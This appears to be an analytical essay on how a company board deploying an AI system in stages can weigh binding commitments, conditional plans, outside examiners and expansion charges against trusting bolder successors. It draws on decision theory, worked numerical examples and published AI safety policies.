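Before a board deploys an AI system in stages, it has to decide how far to trust the people who will vote on the next stage. The arguments of McClennen, Verbeek and Pettigrew suggest four questions that the board should answer first, although the three did not write for AI developers.

1. If the next board accepts more risk, will that be because it has learned something, or only because it minds losses less?
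2. Would today's board refuse to launch if it could not trust its successors?
3. Is a lock available, and what does it cost?
4. Will the same people decide?

To start on the question about learning, the board can write down what evidence would persuade it to expand. In the staged launch, today's board would expand if the chance of loss were below about 1.1%, and its bolder successors would expand if it were below about 3.3%. Both would expand if the tested chance of loss were 0.5%, and neither would at 5%. They would disagree only if the result fell between the two thresholds, so a board that expects a result outside that range has little need of a lock.

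The other questions help the board choose between a lock and trust. The board's successors gain from a plan of restraint only if the board would otherwise have declined to launch or bought a lock. If new directors will decide, today's board has more reason to rely on a lock, as long as it costs no more than 3.

### What a rigid lock gives up

In the original example, nothing could happen after the launch to make today's board want to expand. Suppose instead that tests during the limited launch have a probability r of revealing a fault that engineers can repair, and that the repair cuts the chance of loss from 2% to 0.1%. Today's cautious board would then count the risk as 0.9 (3 × 0.1% × 300), so it would gain 9.1 by expanding. Without a repair, the chance of loss stays at 2% and expanding is still worth −8 to it.

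Suppose also that risk tolerance is certain to rise. The later board will then expand whatever the tests show, and an unlocked launch is worth this much to today's board:

3 + 9.1r − 8(1 − r) = −5 + 17.1r

A rigid lock prevents expansion after good results as well as bad ones, so it is worth 2 for any r. The lock is better when r is below about 0.41. Above that, today's board does better by leaving its successors free, even though it would disapprove of what they would do without a repair.

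The board could also plan to expand only after a repair. If its successors keep to this plan, it is worth 3 + 9.1r, which is better than the rigid lock at every r and better than an unlocked launch unless the repair is certain. If the board needed a binding contract to enforce the condition, and the contract reduced the value by 1 as the lock does, the plan would be worth 2 + 9.1r, which is still better than an unlocked launch when r is below 7/8.

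*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. In this model, a pilot has value only because it improves what the firm can do at a later decision. A rigid lock removes the later decision, so the board gains nothing from its tests, although it still earns something from the limited launch.

AI developers already make conditional plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a particular response if a model reaches a preset capability threshold. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments are usually much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they involve more complex behaviour, but that they can achieve much more.

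### Who reads the test results?

The conditional plan loses value if the later board can reinterpret the tests. Suppose that when there has been no repair, the later board still declares the product safe enough with probability m. The plan is then worth

3 + 9.1r − 8m(1 − r)

| Probability of a repair (r) | Rigid lock | Unlocked launch | Conditional plan, kept | Conditional plan, with half the bad results misread |
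|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | −3.29 | 3.91 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −1.58 | 4.82 | 1.62 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.84 | 6.64 | 4.24 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.26 | 8.46 | 6.86 |

When r is 0.2, the rigid lock is the better choice if m is above about 0.44. If the later board always finds a reason to expand, m is 1 and the plan is worth no more than an unlocked launch.

The same formula covers a board that writes no condition and is unsure whether its successors will change, with m as the probability that they do. If the board can learn nothing, the lock is worth adopting once m exceeds 0.125. With r at 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.44.

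People can misread results without being dishonest. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to slow down or stop alone if it had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite in February 2026, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that because of this he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

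Tests are also often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings or that they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

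A board therefore has to specify what should happen if the tests are inconclusive. In that case, it would expand under the rule "expand unless the tests show danger" but not under "expand only if the tests show safety". Today's board in the staged launch wants the second rule, because an uninformative test leaves the chance of loss at 2%.

The institution could let an outsider apply the rule. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) study savers who expect to be tempted to overspend but will later learn more about how much they need the money. If an outsider can verify what the saver learns, a contract that depends on that information avoids the temptation and gives the saver the best possible result.

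Suppose r is 0.2 and today's board expects its successors to misread half the bad results. Its best alternative is the rigid lock, worth 2, so it would give up as much as 2.82 to have an examiner who was always right. It should not simply pick the strictest examiner, because it loses 9.1 if expansion is wrongly blocked after a repair and 8 if expansion is wrongly allowed without one.

If only the later self can see the new information, the earlier self must give up either some control or some flexibility. Suppose a saver's need for money now will turn out to be either low or 50% higher. Amador and colleagues show that if the saver's β is two thirds or less, the best rule makes them save the same amount either way. If β is higher, meaning the bias is weaker, the best rule leaves them some choice. They suggest that similar reasoning could justify a cap on government spending, if each administration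 values spending more than citizens do.

A board could similarly use a charge on expansion, although this is an inference from their work, not their proposal. Expansion is worth 9.7 to the later board after a repair and 4 without one. If expansion cost the company 5, the later board would expand only after a repair, even if nobody else could read the tests. Today's board would then get 3 + 4.1r.

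The charge fails if the later board hardly minds losses. If it counted them at a tenth of their face value, expansion without a repair would be worth 9.4 to it. A charge high enough to prevent that would cost more than the 9.1 today's board gains from a safe expansion, so a flat ban would be better.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) reach a related result for regulators in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their model, a developer learns privately about a technology's harms and wants to take the technology further than the regulator does, perhaps because the developer is less averse to risk. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly. Under the rule with the best worst-case outcome, the developer pays a fixed fee, can proceed freely up to a hard limit, and must then stop, whatever it has learned.

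Without the limit, a long run without disaster can make the developer just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The limit can move only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

If we treat today's board as the regulator, it should let its successors act freely within the limited launch, but leave the decision to go beyond it to someone who still gives losses triple weight. This is again an inference, since Koh and Sanguanmoo do not discuss successive boards. Their rule also guards against the worst case, so it may be too strict for a board that has good evidence about what its successors will learn.

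### Arguments for binding and for flexible commitments

Some writers on AI have used the story of Ulysses to argue for binding commitments. The forum post *Humanity Needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* proposes that people continue to pursue AI but choose their limits in advance. An article in *Time* argues that governments need a conditional safety treaty in place before AI reaches general human abilities, which might take only a single breakthrough and a few months of training.

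Karnofsky argues for flexibility. A rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't. People who find a rule unreasonable may also satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Karnofsky thinks that pausing alone could one day be right, but he wouldn't promise to do it, because he doubts that he could describe the right circumstances in advance. They depend on the political climate and on what evidence other people would find convincing.

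In his experience, a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's goal of making its models resist attempts to extract weapons advice led many departments with other priorities to cooperate. Its more distant security goals, which people generally took to include protection from state-backed thieves, seemed so hard to achieve that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

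This is a strong argument against promises that cannot be drafted well, but a weaker answer to the worry that later leaders will care less about the risk. Karnofsky accepts that such policies work mostly because people at the company take them seriously, and a board that expects its successors to mind losses less cannot count on having such people.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objects that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answers this kind of objection by saying that the revision took about a year of effort, so the company could not in practice change its policy whenever it liked.

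The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it. Habryka still thinks people should hold a company accountable for breaking its promises. Karnofsky wants some friction when a company revises its policy, but he wants people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment.

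This disagreement affects whether reputation can restrain a later board. If the public penalises only changes it finds unjustified, a board with persuasive arguments for expansion might break its word without harming its reputation.

Williams and Freund consider a company that has promised to pause but no longer expects to keep that promise. It can pause anyway and fall behind. It can leave the promise in place but use an escape clause, which gives it an incentive to argue that its models add little risk even when they add a lot. Or it can withdraw the promise openly, which is the option Williams and Freund prefer.

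They also suggest unconditional commitments that would require Anthropic to give up relatively little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve any release above a certain capability level. A company can make such promises without predicting what its tests will show.

*AI companies commitments*, another forum post, recommends that developers tie their promises to warning signs, so that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what to do if the signs appear. It also recommends that developers distinguish plans from binding commitments. By that standard, Amodei states a plan when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The condition depends on what the company's leaders believe at the time, and leaders who had grown more tolerant of risk might set a lower standard for "safely".

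A promise can also depend on what competitors do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome a prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one is not. A developer that promises to hold back if its rival does gives the rival a reason to do the same, which a promise to hold back regardless would not. Karnofsky doubts that AI companies are in this position. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity, and that a company can't easily find out how good its competitors' safeguards are.

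### When the later board knows more

A company can learn some things only by launching, and it cannot list them all beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "awareness of unawareness" for an agent's suspicion that it has overlooked some possibility. A conditional plan covers only the possibilities today's board has thought of, so the board has a reason to leave its successors some discretion.

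*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* similarly recommends that regulators make planned revision the default for new technologies, because they start with little information and the technology keeps changing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveys developers' own policies and finds that they also allow for updates as companies learn more about the risks.

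The later board's freedom should depend partly on where its knowledge comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about a technology's risks over time, and finds that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption.

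In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) shows that the conclusion can change if regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. The staged launch is closer to Gans's case because the company needs a launched product to run its tests.

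Suppose the company could withdraw the product at the first sign of trouble and so limit the loss to 100. Like the free insurance in the original example, this would make expansion worthwhile even to today's board, which would then have no reason to restrain its successors. But an AI developer can't always withdraw a release as it could shut down a service it runs itself, because it can't recall model weights that other people have downloaded.

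Deferring in this way is not naive choice, since the board expects its successors to be bolder. It judges that their knowledge will matter more than their attitude to losses. This reasoning supports deferring to them on factual questions, such as how likely a loss is, but not on how heavily to weigh a loss, unless experience has also taught them something about how bad it would be.

### When the members will change

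Sophisticated planning suits a body with changing members because it requires nothing of future members. It works even if they would gain nothing from the plan and feel no loyalty to the people who made it.

Its weakness is that many locks are easy to remove. Suppose no test result can be good news and the later board will lift the lock with probability s. A locked launch is then worth 2 − 8s to today's board, so it should decline to launch if s is above one in four. The probability may well be higher than that for a safety policy that the board can amend by a simple majority. A contract with an outside examiner, or a law, is harder for the later board to undo alone.

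Today's board can also influence who succeeds it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) warns that outsiders may struggle to judge whether a commitment is credible, because AI work is complex and hard to evaluate. It suggests asking instead how to assess a developer's trustworthiness apart from its explicit promises. A board choosing new directors faces a similar question. If it appoints people whose earlier decisions show that they already count losses three times over, a change in preferences is less likely and the board has less need of a lock.

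### When both boards gain from restraint

Resolve can achieve more than any lock if the later directors are capable of resolve. If they apply the original standard honestly, today's board gets the full 3 + 9.1r without paying for a lock, an examiner or a charge. They can also apply that standard to a result that no contract covers.

But McClennen's mutual-benefit condition fails if today's board would have launched unlocked anyway, and the prospect of good news makes this more likely.

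| What today's board can use if it does not trust its successors | When it would launch unlocked anyway |
|---|---|
| No lock | r above about 0.29 |
| A rigid lock costing 1 | r above about 0.41 |
| A contract costing 1 that allows expansion only after a repair | r above about 0.88 |

An enforceable contract can therefore strengthen the case for resolve even if nobody signs it. Suppose r is 0.5. With only a rigid lock available, today's board would launch unlocked, and its successors would have no obligation to follow the plan. With the contract available, today's board would sign it unless it trusted its successors. The successors then do better by voluntarily keeping to the contract's terms, because the company saves the 1 that the contract would have cost. This extends McClennen's condition to a case he does not discuss.

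Competition weakens the later directors' reason for restraint, because a developer may launch anyway to keep up with its rivals. Such a developer has a greater need for rules that also bind its rivals, like the waiting periods Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic hopes to formalise its own voluntary steps in this direction over time, but until it does, its later leaders can reverse them.
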